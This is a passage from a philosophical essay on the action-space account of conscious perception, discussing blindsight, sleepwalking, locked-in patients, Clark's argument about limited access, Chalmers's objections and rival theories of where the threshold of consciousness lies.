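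The kitchen example illustrates well what the account means by availability to planning. But the case isn't much of a test, since the account could have accommodated any of the three answers. To make it a test, we would need a way to find out how much sleepwalkers experience without relying on how flexibly they behave.

In 2024, Cataldi, Siclari and colleagues recorded people's brain activity during episodes of sleepwalking and related disorders, and interviewed them immediately afterwards. People described an experience after more than half of the episodes. After about a fifth, they said they had experienced nothing, and after the rest, they thought they had experienced something but couldn't remember what. Brain activity before the episodes with experiences resembled the activity that precedes reports of dreaming.

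So it is probably wrong to assign all sleepwalkers to one intermediate state, since some episodes seem to involve vivid experience and others none. The reports also don't show that people consciously saw the room they were in. A man who runs for the door because he dreams that the ceiling is falling is experiencing a dreamed ceiling, and he may or may not consciously see the real door. The action-space account predicts that he sees the real door more fully the more he could do with it besides run through it, such as notice that it was locked and go to a window. Researchers could test this by interviewing sleepwalkers and comparing what they say they saw with how flexibly they had just dealt with it.

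### Paralysis

DF can act on features that she doesn't consciously see. People with locked-in syndrome are awake, aware and able to see consciously, but they are almost completely paralysed, and many can move only their eyes. If consciously seeing a cup required the ability to reach for it, they couldn't consciously see one.

Silverman discusses the extreme case of a patient who can't move any part of her body. He thinks that being conscious of something involves being disposed to act or communicate in certain ways, and that paralysis blocks these dispositions without removing them. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break if it falls. In the same way, the patient would say what she sees if she stopped being paralysed. One might object that a dead person would also say what was in front of him if he stopped being dead. Silverman replies that the patient,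 unlike the dead person, still has the disposition, because the right sort of activity is still going on in her brain.

That is a sensible distinction, but it relies heavily on the brain activity. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, whom Silverman criticises, think that consciousness depends on functions such as attention and working memory, and that behaviour is only our evidence for them. They can say that a locked-in patient is conscious because these functions are intact, without mentioning what she would do if she could move. Silverman objects that we can't explain what these functions are without saying what behaviour they make possible. He may be right, but that would show only that we need behaviour to *identify* the functions.

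The action-space account handles locked-in patients better than theories that rely on movement itself, because it relies on planning. A locked-in patient can still work out how to reach around a milk jug to a cup, even though she can't carry out the movement. But she knows she can't, and the account depends on what she takes herself to be able to do. Its defenders can again say that she implicitly takes herself to be able to reach the cup while judging that she can't. This is believable in the first weeks after a stroke, but harder to believe after ten years of paralysis.

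She can still do other things with what she sees, such as counting the cups, noticing that one has moved, or using her eyes to ask a nurse for a drink. These abilities are enough to keep her within the account, although, like the stargazer's, they involve hardly any bodily action. A useful test would be to ask people with long-term paralysis whether objects have come to look any different. If a cup looks the same as ever to someone who long ago stopped thinking of it as within reach, reaching probably contributes little to how it looks.

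### The trouble with relying on reports

In all the human cases, researchers judge whether someone is conscious of a thing mainly by what she says or which button she presses. But reporting is itself something people decide to do, based on what they perceive and what the experimenter wants. If a perception couldn't reach a person's planning, she couldn't report it either, or could do so only with prompting, and researchers would classify it as unconscious whether or not it felt like anything. The match between reported experience and availability to planning is therefore partly a product of the method. DF would be just as unable to describe the angle of the slot if she experienced it but the experience never reached the systems she uses to describe things.

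The match still has some evidential value, because it could have failed to appear. GY might have reported vivid experiences in his blind field but been unable to do anything else with them, or he might have planned freely around objects there while insisting that he saw nothing. Nobody has described a clear case of either kind, and the second would have been very damaging to the account. But researchers who think that all perception is conscious can accept the match too. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should start by assuming that all perception is conscious, and extends the discussion to vision for action.

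The human patients also have language, concepts and, in most cases, years of ordinary sight before their injuries. When they can no longer use what they detect to plan, they usually stop reporting that they see it. That is good evidence that reporting and planning are correlated in humans. It doesn't show that every perceiver needs to plan in order to see, because a creature whose detection was never connected to planning might be conscious in a different way, and it couldn't tell us.

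## Does the account explain why seeing feels like anything?

Even if people reported experiences exactly when what they detected was available to their planning, we still wouldn't know why this availability should feel like anything. *Knowing What We Can Do* accepts that it must explain this. Its explanation starts from Andy Clark's argument in "A case where access implies qualia?" (2000). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or coffee smells.

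Clark was answering Block, who distinguished phenomenal consciousness from "access consciousness", his term for cognitive access, and warned philosophers not to treat them as the same thing. In *Access and Qualia*, a summary of his argument, Clark agrees that the two ideas differ. But he argues that in at least one kind of case, once we know enough about the creature's access, we can't even conceive of its having no experience.

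### A creature that knows which sense it is using

Clark imagines a creature that reliably tells objects apart by sight, touch and smell. It could presumably do this without experiencing anything, as a sorting machine might. He then varies how much the creature knows about how it tells the objects apart.

If a perceiver has no access to what makes its senses different, it can't tell whether it has just found out an apple's size by looking or by touch. It therefore won't claim that the two differ. If it has complete access, it can list everything that distinguishes seeing a size from feeling one. These differences concern which information it gets and how much, and Clark sees no need to suppose that such a difference feels like anything.

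In the interesting case, which lies between these, the creature knows without working it out that it learned the apple's size by sight and not by touch, but all it can say about the difference is that the two are just different. Clark thinks it must then report that seeing and touching feel different. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Ward, Roberts and Clark say that creatures with this limited, direct access live in a "zombie-free zone".

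Clark claims that limited access is enough for experience, not that complete access rules it out. His argument therefore doesn't have the odd implication that learning more about one's senses would make one's experience disappear. People couldn't easily test this on themselves anyway, since learning about vision from a textbook doesn't give them direct access.

In the 2000 paper, Clark also suggested that the creature has access to "the specific battery of skills that we could have deployed". Seeing an apple lets it pick the apple out by colour from across the room, while touching the apple lets it pick the apple out by temperature. The action-space account develops this suggestion by treating the skills as the possible actions that perception makes available, and direct access to them as the ability to fit them into what one is doing without a prompt. DF and blindsight patients have some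 of the skills but lack direct access to them, which is why, on this view, they don't say that seeing the slot or the target feels like anything.

The two halves don't fit together perfectly. Clark's creature talks about feelings because it has little to say about the difference between its senses, but someone poised over an action space may have a lot to say. She can say that she could find the red cup on a white table, or put it with the tomatoes. If she could describe all her relevant abilities, she would be more like the creature with complete access, which gave us no reason to think it felt anything. The best reply is probably that she knows *that* she can pick out the cup, but has no access to what enables her to.

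Another difficulty is that Clark's argument depends on what the creature would say under questioning. Ward, Roberts and Clark add that the creature must judge that it has experiences "if" it is capable of judging. But they want the account to cover perceivers without concepts, and a dog makes no claims about what seeing is like. They could say that the dog has the same kind of access but can't comment on it. In that case a creature's comments are only evidence, and we still need to know why the access feels like something to the dog.

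### Explaining experience or explaining what people say

Chalmers objected that Clark's original argument explains only why the creature would *judge or report* that it has experiences. We could build a robot with a camera, a touch sensor and a limited ability to monitor both, and it might report that seeing and touching simply feel different. Its program would fully explain the report, but we could still wonder whether the report was true.

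Clark's answer has to be that once we have properly imagined the creature's access, we can't imagine it without experience. This claim goes beyond predicting the creature's reports and taking them at face value. Chalmers disagrees, since he holds that we can conceive of a zombie that is physically identical to a conscious person, and so has exactly the same access, but has no experience. Readers who try the exercise will get different results, and it isn't clear how either side could correct the other.

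Chalmers and Clark agree about much of the mechanism, though. Chalmers (2018) discusses the "meta-problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling and say the things they do about it. His own explanation, from the 1990s, relies on immediate knowledge. If a computer system reports a green object, it can explain that it is representing one. If asked why it thinks so, it may have no further reason to give, because it has no access to the mechanism and simply finds itself in that state. Clark built on this idea, adding that the system also has direct access to which sense is involved.

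Chalmers doubts that the addition helps, because we know our beliefs just as directly. People can tell without evidence that they *believe* something and don't merely want it to be true, yet this difference rarely puzzles them the way the look of red does. Since direct access to our attitudes doesn't produce the puzzle, it is unclear why direct access to our senses should.

The same objection applies to the action-space version. Believing and wanting also make different actions available. If I believe there is cake in the kitchen, I can tell a guest where to find it, and if I only want there to be cake, I can't. I know immediately which state I am in, but the difference doesn't seem to be an indescribable quality. This objection is serious because it arises even if we grant Clark that explaining people's judgments about experience is enough.

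An idea that Chalmers considers might help. Derk Pereboom and others suggest that the mind represents its own states as having simple qualities they don't really have, much as vision may represent objects as having simple colours. The visual system has to track which objects affect it alike, and recording each similarity separately would be inefficient. It could instead encode colours on a red–green scale, a blue–yellow scale and a brightness scale, and treat each position on these scales as a quality of the object. An action-space theorist could say that red seems simple because a marker like this stands in for many sorting abilities. Beliefs wouldn't need such a marker, since we already identify them by what they are about.

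But Chalmers points out that people can fairly easily accept that tomatoes lack the simple redness they seem to have, yet find it much harder to accept that their *experiences* lack the qualities they seem to have. So even a good explanation of why colours seem simple would not explain this resistance.

Clark gave a different answer in 2019 with Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson, which is quoted in Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*. They say they aim to explain the "behaviours and verbal reports" associated with the hard problem. On their account, the brain infers the causes of its sensory input. It becomes especially certain of some intermediate conclusions, such as that there is something red here, but remains less certain about what in the world is responsible, and this makes experience seem separate from the world. This explanation relies on certainty, while the 2000 paper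 relied on access to skills, but Chalmers's original objection applies to both.

### Mary and the rose

Ward, Roberts and Clark reply to that objection by rejecting the idea of experience behind it. As representationalists, they think that having an experience consists entirely in representing the world as being a certain way. Their version is distinctive in holding that experience represents the world as offering possibilities for action.

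Representationalists distinguish the properties that an experience has from the properties it represents things as having. A picture of a fire, for example, isn't hot. Similarly, when someone sees a red tomato, her experience may only represent the tomato as red, without anything in her having a special quality of "phenomenal redness". If so, nobody has any reason to believe in the property that Chalmers wants explained.

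Frank Jackson's story of Mary seems to show that there *is* such a property. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what red looks like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson originally concluded that some facts about experience aren't physical. He later changed his mind, and Ward, Roberts and Clark follow his later view. On that view, Mary enters a representational state that is new to her because nothing in her room could put her in it.

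They describe this state in terms of actions. Mary directly grasps that seeing the rose lets her find it among leaves, group it with other red things and keep track of it by its colour. She may well say "So red things look like *this*!", but they think "this" refers to how her experience represents the rose, not to a new property of the experience. They add that what she says about the new qualities is true if we interpret it properly, and they don't claim that she is under an illusion when she says that seeing the rose is unlike seeing anything in her room.

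This explains fairly well why Mary's books couldn't prepare her. Reading that people sort roses with tomatoes didn't leave her poised to do so by sight. But representing something isn't enough for experience, because some representations are unconscious. Whatever turns DF's hand to fit the slot presumably represents the slot's angle in some sense, yet she doesn't see the angle. Ward, Roberts and Clark therefore also require that what is represented be ready for use in planning. We can then ask why representing an angle should feel like something if the representation can be used in planning, but not if it only guides the hand.

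They would answer that being felt just is being represented in this way. The objector will say that this leaves out exactly what she was asking about. Chalmers presses the point more formally in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006). He considers philosophers who explain Mary's situation by some special feature of the concepts people use to think about experience, and argues that no such feature can both have a physical explanation and account for what Mary learns. Much the same argument applies to limited access. If a zombie would have limited access too, it can't be what gives Mary her new knowledge, since a zombie Mary would leave the room and learn nothing about what red is like. If a zombie would lack it, limited access has no physical explanation.

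Clark can accept that a physical duplicate of Mary would have her access and still deny that we can conceive of the duplicate as a zombie. This position is consistent, but it relies on the same claim about conceivability that Chalmers rejected at the start. Ward, Roberts and Clark call their opponents' idea of experience "non-mandatory", and they have shown that one can reject it without contradiction, but their own idea isn't mandatory either.

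White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, gives a reason to expect this kind of stalemate. Each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain why people report that consciousness is puzzling. Someone who believes in irreducible qualities can say that we report them because we have them, and Clark can say that we report them because our access is limited. White argues that we can't determine which explanation is correct. If so, we could fully explain why Mary says what she says and still not know whether her experience involves anything more than being poised to act.

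### What kind of knowledge is it?

Some philosophers who are suspicious of the search for this kind of explanation have also criticised the account. They were responding to Ward's *The 'Agent' in Magenta*, which builds a theory of colour experience from the colours a person can tell apart.

Ward first imagines showing a viewer pairs of coloured chips and asking whether they are the same or different. The viewer can discriminate two colours if her answers are right more often than chance. She may be unable to tell red 234 from red 235, or red 235 from red 236, but still able to tell 234 from 236. Enough of these tests would give a map of every colour she can see, with dimensions for hue, brightness and saturation. According to Ward, the viewer sees a particular shade when she implicitly knows that she has the abilities belonging to one point on the map.

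He asks why having these abilities should feel like anything and suggests that integration with planning might be the answer. But he leaves a full defence for elsewhere and supposes for the sake of argument that someone can provide one. If so, he thinks the map would be a good candidate for a reductive explanation of colour experience, one that explains experience in terms of something more basic. The map has a place for every colour we can experience, and the relations between its points match the relations between the colours.

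Myin and Hutto (2009), in *Enacting is enough*, ask what "implicit knowledge" means here. On a strong reading, the perceiver or her brain represents her abilities, and using this representation gives her the experience. On a weak reading, she just has and exercises the abilities, and "knowledge" is a way of talking about the pattern they form. They think neither reading gives Ward what he wants.

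On the strong reading, the knowledge put into words would be something like "I could tell this colour from all the others, in the way its place in colour space dictates." Myin and Hutto see no evidence that such a content exists anywhere in people's heads, and it certainly doesn't come to mind when someone looks at a tomato. They also object that the strong reading makes experience an extra product that processes without experience must somehow generate. The account would then be a form of cognitivism, the view that the mind works by storing and using representations. That would be awkward for a theory that leans towards enactivism, which explains perception by an organism's active engagement with its surroundings.

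Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, had made a similar complaint about O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory. He calls enactivism "conservative" if it says that knowledge mediates between the organism and its experience, and "radical" if it does without such knowledge. This sense of "conservative" is unrelated to the conservative horn of the dilemma about animals. Hutto thinks that talking about knowledge makes it easy to treat practical skill as knowledge of rules. Ryle had warned that this leads to a regress, because if acting skilfully meant consulting a rule, one would need another rule to know when and how to apply the first.

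Hutto compares the perceiver to a falling rock. An equation describes how the rock accelerates, but nobody thinks the rock has mastered the equation. The regularities in how our senses respond to objects may likewise be descriptions that theorists construct and perceivers don't use. O'Regan and Noë wrote that even a broken missile guidance system has an "ineffectual mastery" of its sensorimotor contingencies. Hutto asks why we shouldn't say that it has perfectly good mastery of different ones. Hurley's problem about thermostats was much the same, since what a system does can't by itself show that it has made a mistake.

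The weak reading avoids all this, but Myin and Hutto argue that it doesn't explain experience by anything more basic. Researchers make colour maps by recording the judgments of people who already see colours. The map is a compact description of what those people experience, so it can't also explain that experience. Other maps are possible too, such as a chart of how similar people judge various colours to be to various sounds. Myin and Hutto see no principled reason to count that chart as less relevant to what colour experience is like.

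They recommend the weak reading and are happy to give up reductive explanation. On their radical enactivism, being perceptually aware just is exercising one's perceptual abilities in dealings with the world that extend over time. They say this isn't behaviourism and doesn't require constant movement. But they think that nothing more basic explains why exercising these abilities amounts to experience, and that looking for such an explanation is futile.

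Myin and Hutto's criticism of the colour map is only partly convincing. Researchers use people's experiences to draw the map, but that alone doesn't prevent it from helping to explain experience. People learned about digestion by studying animals that could already digest, and went on to explain it by chemistry. The more important question is whether something could have the abilities without experience. Blindsight patients seem to have some of them, which is a problem for Ward's idea that the map itself could explain experience, and at least as serious a problem for radical enactivism. DF exercises a visual ability when she turns her hand to match the slot. If experience is just the exercise of perceptual abilities, Myin and Hutto need to say why she isn't aware of the slot's angle, and it is hard to see how they could without mentioning what she can't do with the information.

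There may also be a reading between their two. The action-space account could say that a perceiver's implicit knowledge of her abilities consists in what she detects reaching her planning without a prompt. This is a causal fact about her, not just a pattern in her judgments, and it distinguishes her from DF. It doesn't require her brain to contain a description of her abilities. Similarly, I can be ready to put out a hand if I trip, even if nothing in me represents that readiness.

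The middle reading works well for identifying which perceptions are conscious, but Clark's explanation of *feeling* seems to need more. His creature has to register that it is seeing rather than touching, and be struck by a difference it can't describe. This requires a little self-knowledge, which a creature could lack and still use what it sees in its plans. Myin and Hutto's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable for this part of the account.

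Myin and Hutto's dilemma resembles the one about liberal and conservative requirements, because in both a weak condition seems to do too little and a strong one too much. But the dilemma about liberal and conservative requirements is about which creatures count as conscious, while theirs is about what kind of explanation an account of experience can give. We might agree that dogs see and thermostats don't, and still disagree about whether anything more basic explains why dogs see. Even the strong reading wouldn't obviously exclude dogs, since Myin and Hutto allow that the knowledge might be in a creature's brain without being available to the creature.

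### Putting the qualities in the objects

Ward has since revised his position. In a 2023 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, he locates the felt qualities of perception in the objects perceived. On such a view, the redness that impresses Mary belongs to the rose. The 2011 answer instead explained that redness by how her experience represents the rose.

The change has some appeal. Someone who looks at a rose and tries to attend to her experience of its colour usually ends up attending to the colour itself. The change also helps with Myin and Hutto's complaint, because nobody has to explain how processes in the head produce an extra inner quality.

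But the rose is there whether or not anyone sees it, and light from it can affect a blindsight patient's brain as well as Mary's. Putting the quality in the rose doesn't explain why contact with it feels like something to Mary and like nothing to the patient. The explanation must mention some difference between the two people. If the difference is that Mary can use what she detects to decide what to do, we still need to explain why that should make her contact with the rose feel like anything.

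Colours that don't belong to any object are another difficulty. In *The 'Agent' in Magenta*, Ward describes someone who stares at a blue patch and then at a black square. She sees an after-image that is deep black and orange at the same time, a colour that the physics of surfaces rules out for any object. He used this case against the sensorimotor theory, arguing that the after-image gets its character from how she could compare it with other colours. Anyone who locates felt qualities in perceived objects has to explain where this quality is. They could reply that the square merely *seems* black and orange, but then the quality is one that her experience represents, and a defender of the 2011 view can say the same about every colour.

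### Can there be experience without access?

Clark's argument was about whether access is enough for experience. Block also challenges the claim that access is *necessary* for experience. The action-space account needs that claim if conscious perception is to be the same thing as direct availability to practical reasoning. In an example from Block's 1995 paper, someone deep in conversation suddenly realises at noon that a noisy drill is running outside and has been for some time. Block thinks she heard it consciously all along but had access to it only from noon.

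The account can treat the drill like the hum of the computer fan, since she might have noticed the drill at once if she had wanted to record the conversation. To refute the account, we would need a case where she experienced the noise but couldn't have used it, whatever her goals were.

Block's best-known evidence comes from experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed several rows of letters, such as three rows of four. People could name only four or five of the twelve letters, though they often said they had seen them all. If a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to tell them which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. So they must have retained information about most of the letters. Block infers that they experienced nearly all of them, although they had access to only a few.

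It isn't certain that they did. Claire Sergent and colleagues reported in 2013 that drawing attention to where a faint pattern had appeared could make people more likely to see it, even up to 400 milliseconds after the pattern had gone. Sperling's tone might similarly have *produced* a detailed experience of one row. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider found in 2009 that people often took rotated or mirror-reversed letters in such displays for normal ones, which suggests that their impression of seeing every letter was partly guesswork. Neither finding proves that the letters outside the chosen row went unseen, since an experience can be vague or mistaken.

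Even if Block is right about what people experienced, Sperling's results don't refute the action-space account. Each row was available until the tone sounded, and people could decide to report any one of them, but not all of them. An action space usually contains actions that exclude one another, just as someone with a full glass of beer can drink it or pour it away, but not both.

Clark and Kiverstein make this issue explicit in *Experience and agency*, their reply to Block's 2007 paper. They doubt that we can make sense of "isolated islets of experience" that aren't even potentially available to a creature's choices. They suggest that the connection between experience and choice may be deeper than arguments about reporting show.

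Block's 2007 paper contains a case closer to an islet. GK, a man with brain damage, could identify a face on his left if it appeared alone, but said he saw nothing there if something else appeared on his right. Even then, an area of his brain that responds to faces was about as active as when he reported seeing a face. Block takes seriously the possibility that GK experienced the face and couldn't know that he did. If so, the action-space account is false. But the only evidence for the experience is this activity, and it is just as possible that the area can be this active without any experience of a face.

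Koch and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Phenomenology without conscious access is a form of consciousness without top-down attention*, agree with Block that such experiences exist. They think these experiences occur when people aren't deliberately directing attention, and speculate that they depend on groups of neurons at the back of the cortex with no access to working memory or planning at the front. That speculation directly contradicts the action-space account, which says experience must reach planning, but confirming it would require an independent sign of experience.

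Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, tried to provide more direct evidence. They arranged for people to lack access to a stimulus while it was present, then asked about its qualities afterwards, and people could judge what it had been like. A second experiment tested whether these judgments came from unconscious processing or from responding only to the moment when the stimulus stopped. The researchers concluded that neither could fully explain the judgments. Each experiment had 40 participants, and the inference still depends on reading a later judgment as a sign of an earlier experience.

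If Amir and colleagues are right, defenders of the action-space account could say that the information was available all along and the question gave people a reason to use it, as when the train passenger remembers that a friend lives nearby. But the experimenters' question was also a prompt, and needing a prompt is supposed to show that blindsight patients lack experience. The defenders would have to distinguish a prompt that gives someone a new goal from a prompt that gets her to use information she didn't know she had. One possible sign is whether she thinks she is guessing, but relying on it would make the account depend on her opinion of her own perception as well as on what she can do with it.

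Mudrik (2025), who also worked on that experiment, has proposed with other researchers that phenomenal content and access are two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than two kinds of it. On this proposal, a state with phenomenal content but no access wouldn't be conscious. That would suit the action-space account, but it mostly changes what the words mean. Block claimed that there is something it is like to be in certain states that we can't access. He could make the same claim in the new vocabulary, so calling those states unconscious doesn't refute it.

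## Where do rival accounts put the threshold, and is it sharp?

Many philosophers agree that a perceiver is conscious because of what it can do with what it detects, but they disagree about what it has to be able to do. On the action-space account, fitting what it detects into its plans is enough. Some accounts require self-knowledge or language, others require only a modest kind of belief, and still others use how an animal learns or whether it is alive as the criterion.

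### The driver and the washing-up

O'Regan holds that consciousness requires two tiers of cognitive access. In his example, an absent-minded driver stops at a red light, so she must have registered the red. At this first tier, she makes use of the fact that her eyes are receiving light in the way typical of red things. To see the light consciously, she would also need access to the fact that she was making use of this fact. O'Regan adds that there must be a self that has this access.

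*The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* explains why O'Regan wants the second tier. It first tries out a definition very close to the action-space account, on which someone is conscious of a sponge's softness if he uses it in rational behaviour, such as deciding and planning. But a man absorbed in a television programme can do this while washing up, since he wipes the plate with the sponge and not the sponge with the plate. People wouldn't ordinarily say he was conscious of the softness, and a dishwashing robot could use it in the same way. Having the robot print a message about checking for softness wouldn't help, because its routine could produce the message automatically. O'Regan thinks we would be more willing to call the robot conscious if it knew what it was doing in a wider context. It would have to be able to turn its attention to the heat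 of the water, the tiredness in its limbs, or the thought that reading a book would be more pleasant.

Much of this wider context is already part of what Ward, Roberts and Clark mean by poise. The robot uses softness for only one purpose, so it fails their condition too. The driver is a better test of how the accounts differ. She could probably describe the car in front if her passenger asked about it, and she would brake if a child ran into the road. What she detects seems as available to new goals as the fields are to the train passenger, so the action-space account should probably count her as seeing the road. O'Regan disagrees because she has no access to her own access. Her inability to recall the road afterwards doesn't settle who is right, since she might have seen it consciously and forgotten it immediately, so the example gives the second tier rather weak support.

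O'Regan also recognises that access to a fact needn't feel like anything, since someone can learn from a book that a sponge is soft. He says that a person squeezing the sponge also has access to signs that she is in contact with the world. What she senses changes when she moves her fingers, it can also change without her doing anything, and a pin hidden in the sponge would seize her attention. This is a sensible description of how perceiving differs from thinking. But a pin seizes a baby's attention too, and it isn't obvious why the baby should need access to that fact before the pin feels like anything.

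He argues that if we required less, there would be nowhere to stop. The digestive and immune systems also interact with their surroundings, and economies are complex, flexible and adaptable, yet presumably none of these feels anything. This position avoids the liberal horn of the dilemma but brings him close to the conservative one. He accepts that babies and animals are conscious only to lesser degrees, and that they may not consciously experience pain as human adults do, "if at all".

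Silverman thinks the second tier is unnecessary. If the driver is ready to think about the red car in front, she isn't looking at it absent-mindedly, whether or not she is also ready to think that *she* sees it. O'Regan himself seems to have relaxed the requirement. Loughlin points out in *Sensorimotor Theory, Cognitive Access and the 'Absolute' Explanatory Gap* that O'Regan's later work with Jan Degenaar describes access as a capacity to use what one perceives in planning, thought and, in typical human adults, speech. This description includes neither a hierarchy nor a self, so it is much closer to the action-space account.

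Loughlin objects that neither version explains why access should be sufficient for experience. He imagines a self-driving car that hackers have reprogrammed to keep breaking the speed limit. It detects a red light, has access to its own access, and brakes hard. Even if it could also diagnose the hack and discuss it in English, we could still ask why any of this should make it conscious. Loughlin concludes that the car has access without experience, because nobody has identified the condition that would be sufficient. This doesn't follow, since a condition can be sufficient even if nobody knows why. He has shown that the theory needs an explanation of why access is sufficient, which Clark tried to give with his argument about limited access.

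### Language or control

Silverman uses "cognitive access" to mean that the whole agent is ready to think, plan or communicate, whereas philosophers usually mean that a representation in the brain is available to other parts of the brain. He prefers his definition because it lets us explain how conscious and absent-minded drivers differ, which a list of brain states wouldn't.

The clearest case is readiness to say what one sees. Silverman wants to exclude a chess program that announces its moves, so he adopts Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's account of language. Agents communicate when they coordinate their behaviour. Their signals begin to resemble language when they are learned and arbitrary. The agents have language proper once their community keeps developing new uses of its signals from earlier ones. Thinking is a silent, shortened form of the same activity. On this view, language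 transforms how someone perceives, rather than just letting her report experiences she would have had anyway.

On its own, this requirement would exclude every infant, so Silverman tentatively allows a second kind of conscious perception. It depends on cognitive control, which means directing one's attention from within for purposes such as long-range planning. He suggests three marks of it:

- The creature's movements are mostly directed towards one object.
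- We can't easily predict changes in its behaviour from its surroundings, and have to know about its internal states or its history.
- Its behaviour has patterns that show up only over longer periods, as planned behaviour does.

These marks have the advantage of being observable, but they may be too easy to meet. The light-seeking toy with a battery gauge moves towards one object, and we can't predict when it will do so without knowing its charge. If we add a timer that makes it ignore lamps at weekends, its behaviour also has a longer pattern. Silverman could say that the toy has very little control and so very little consciousness, but most people would say it has none. The marks describe how controlled behaviour looks from outside, whereas the action-space account also requires the behaviour to come from perception that the creature can fit to different goals.

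### What counts as a belief?

On Michael Tye's theory, a perceptual state crosses the threshold into consciousness if it represents the world without concepts and is poised to affect the perceiver's beliefs and desires. Silverman (2015) explains in *Tying the Knot* that Tye identifies the way an experience feels with what it represents, while Clark identifies it with an ability that the brain's representations help to make possible. Both hold that the information must be ready for use, Tye in forming beliefs and Clark in deciding what to do.

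Much then depends on what counts as a belief. If beliefs require concepts in Evans's sense, Tye is on the conservative horn, but he sets the standard low. According to *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, he counts a creature as having beliefs if it learns from its senses and adapts flexibly to new circumstances, and does both by means of an inner representation whose content explains its behaviour. Automatic reactions and the simplest conditioning therefore aren't enough. Tye thinks honeybees meet this standard and caterpillars don't.

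*Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* presents Tye with a dilemma based on blindsight. Patients get better at blindsight tasks with practice, and a written word such as "river" or "money" in the blind field can affect how a patient understands the spoken word "bank". If what bees do amounts to belief, perhaps these responses do too, and Tye would have to say that the patients see the words consciously. If the patients' responses don't amount to belief, bees may not have beliefs either.

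The argument assumes that blindsight patients experience nothing in the blind field, which Phillips disputes. It also treats two different achievements as alike. The patient doesn't do anything with the word "river", which only biases her towards one meaning of "bank", whereas a bee uses a landmark to find its way home. So the dilemma is a bigger problem for a theory that relies on a thin notion of belief than for one whose test is whether a creature can use what it detects, unprompted, for its own ends.

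### Learning as a marker

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose "unlimited associative learning", an open-ended ability to learn what leads to what, as a marker of consciousness. They don't try to say what consciousness consists in. An animal with this ability can learn the significance of a new combination of features, such as a particular shape, colour and smell occurring together, or of a new sequence of its own movements. It can learn despite a gap between a signal and what follows, and it can build on what it has already learned. It can also revise how much it values something, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did with the food.

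Ginsburg and Jablonka model their account on research into the origin of life. A system that can pass on an unlimited variety of hereditary differences must already have the rest of the machinery of life, so this kind of heredity is a good sign that the system is alive. Similarly, they argue that open-ended learning requires an animal to combine features into wholes, attend to some of them, remember them for a while, evaluate them, and distinguish changes it has caused from other changes in the world. They think an animal that does all this together is at least minimally conscious.

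Using a marker avoids the conservative horn, because an animal that fails the test might still be conscious. It could still be too liberal, since something might learn this way and feel nothing. People show some effects of learning without awareness. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* describes an experiment in which people had learned to associate an angry face with a blast of noise. The face still produced bodily signs of fear when they weren't aware of seeing it. This is much simpler than the learning Ginsburg and Jablonka have in mind, but it shows why they need evidence that people can't do the more complicated kind when they are unaware of what they are meant to learn about.

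*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) recommends a method that could provide such evidence. Its "theory-light" approach assumes only that conscious perception helps a creature with a cluster of abilities. Birch thinks that applying a complete theory of human consciousness to other animals assumes too much, and that collecting facts about their behaviour without any theory isn't enough. Researchers using his approach can look for abilities that occur together in an animal and fail together under conditions that stop people from seeing a stimulus consciously. Planning might belong to the cluster. If so, it would be a good sign of consciousness even if the action-space account is wrong about what consciousness is.

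### Does it matter whether the perceiver is alive?

Some enactivists think all these accounts leave out the most basic requirement. A living cell's chemical reactions make the membrane that holds those reactions together, and if they stop, the cell falls apart. Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Thompson argues that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going. Sugar is food *for* a bacterium because of what the bacterium needs.

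Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity*, accepts much of the sensorimotor theory but wants to connect it with an account of the self. He replaces the mind-body problem with what he calls the "body-body problem" of how the body as one experiences it relates to the organism one is. He thinks only a self-maintaining system has a self to which sensorimotor knowledge could belong. A guided missile adjusts to its target, but observers merely attribute mastery to it.

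This could answer Hurley's question about why an animal's behavior can be a mistake when a thermostat's can't. An animal that eats the wrong berry fails by a standard that its own survival sets. But being alive can't be sufficient for consciousness, or every bacterium and blade of grass would be conscious, which is the liberal horn of the dilemma again. If being alive is only necessary, we still need another criterion for which living things experience anything.

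Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, deny that being alive is even necessary for conscious perception. They accept that it may help to explain how humans acquire the ability to perceive, as scaffolding may help to explain how people built a bridge, but they don't think it is part of what conscious perception is. One of their arguments uses Donald Davidson's "swampman", who comes into existence as an adult human by a cosmic accident. He didn't develop his own way of engaging with the world, but they see no reason to think that his experience would be any less vivid. Swampman is also awkward for Silverman's account, because swampman has never belonged to a community whose language developed, yet it seems odd to say that he can't see things as we do until he has talked with other people.

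Degenaar and O'Regan then imagine two systems. The first is alive but can sense only a missile's target, and it gets nutrients when it guides the missile well. The second walks, talks, responds to people's emotions and writes papers about the mystery of its own consciousness, but it runs on batteries and can't repair itself. They think life-based enactivists must attribute experience to the first and deny it to the second. They are wrong about the first, because Degenaar and O'Regan themselves define these enactivists as treating life as necessary for experience, not sufficient, so Thompson can say that neither system experiences anything.

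The main disagreement is about the second system. Degenaar and O'Regan argue that people learn to talk about conscious perception without knowing anything about metabolism, so it would be strange if we had to find out whether something eats before we could say whether it sees. But people also learned to talk about water without knowing any chemistry, and its chemistry turned out to be what made it water. Also, everything people had learned to describe as seeing was alive, so their use of the word can hardly show whether life matters. The 2011 version of the action-space account does not require a perceiver to be alive, so its supporters agree with Degenaar and O'Regan on this point.

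### Giving the action space a body

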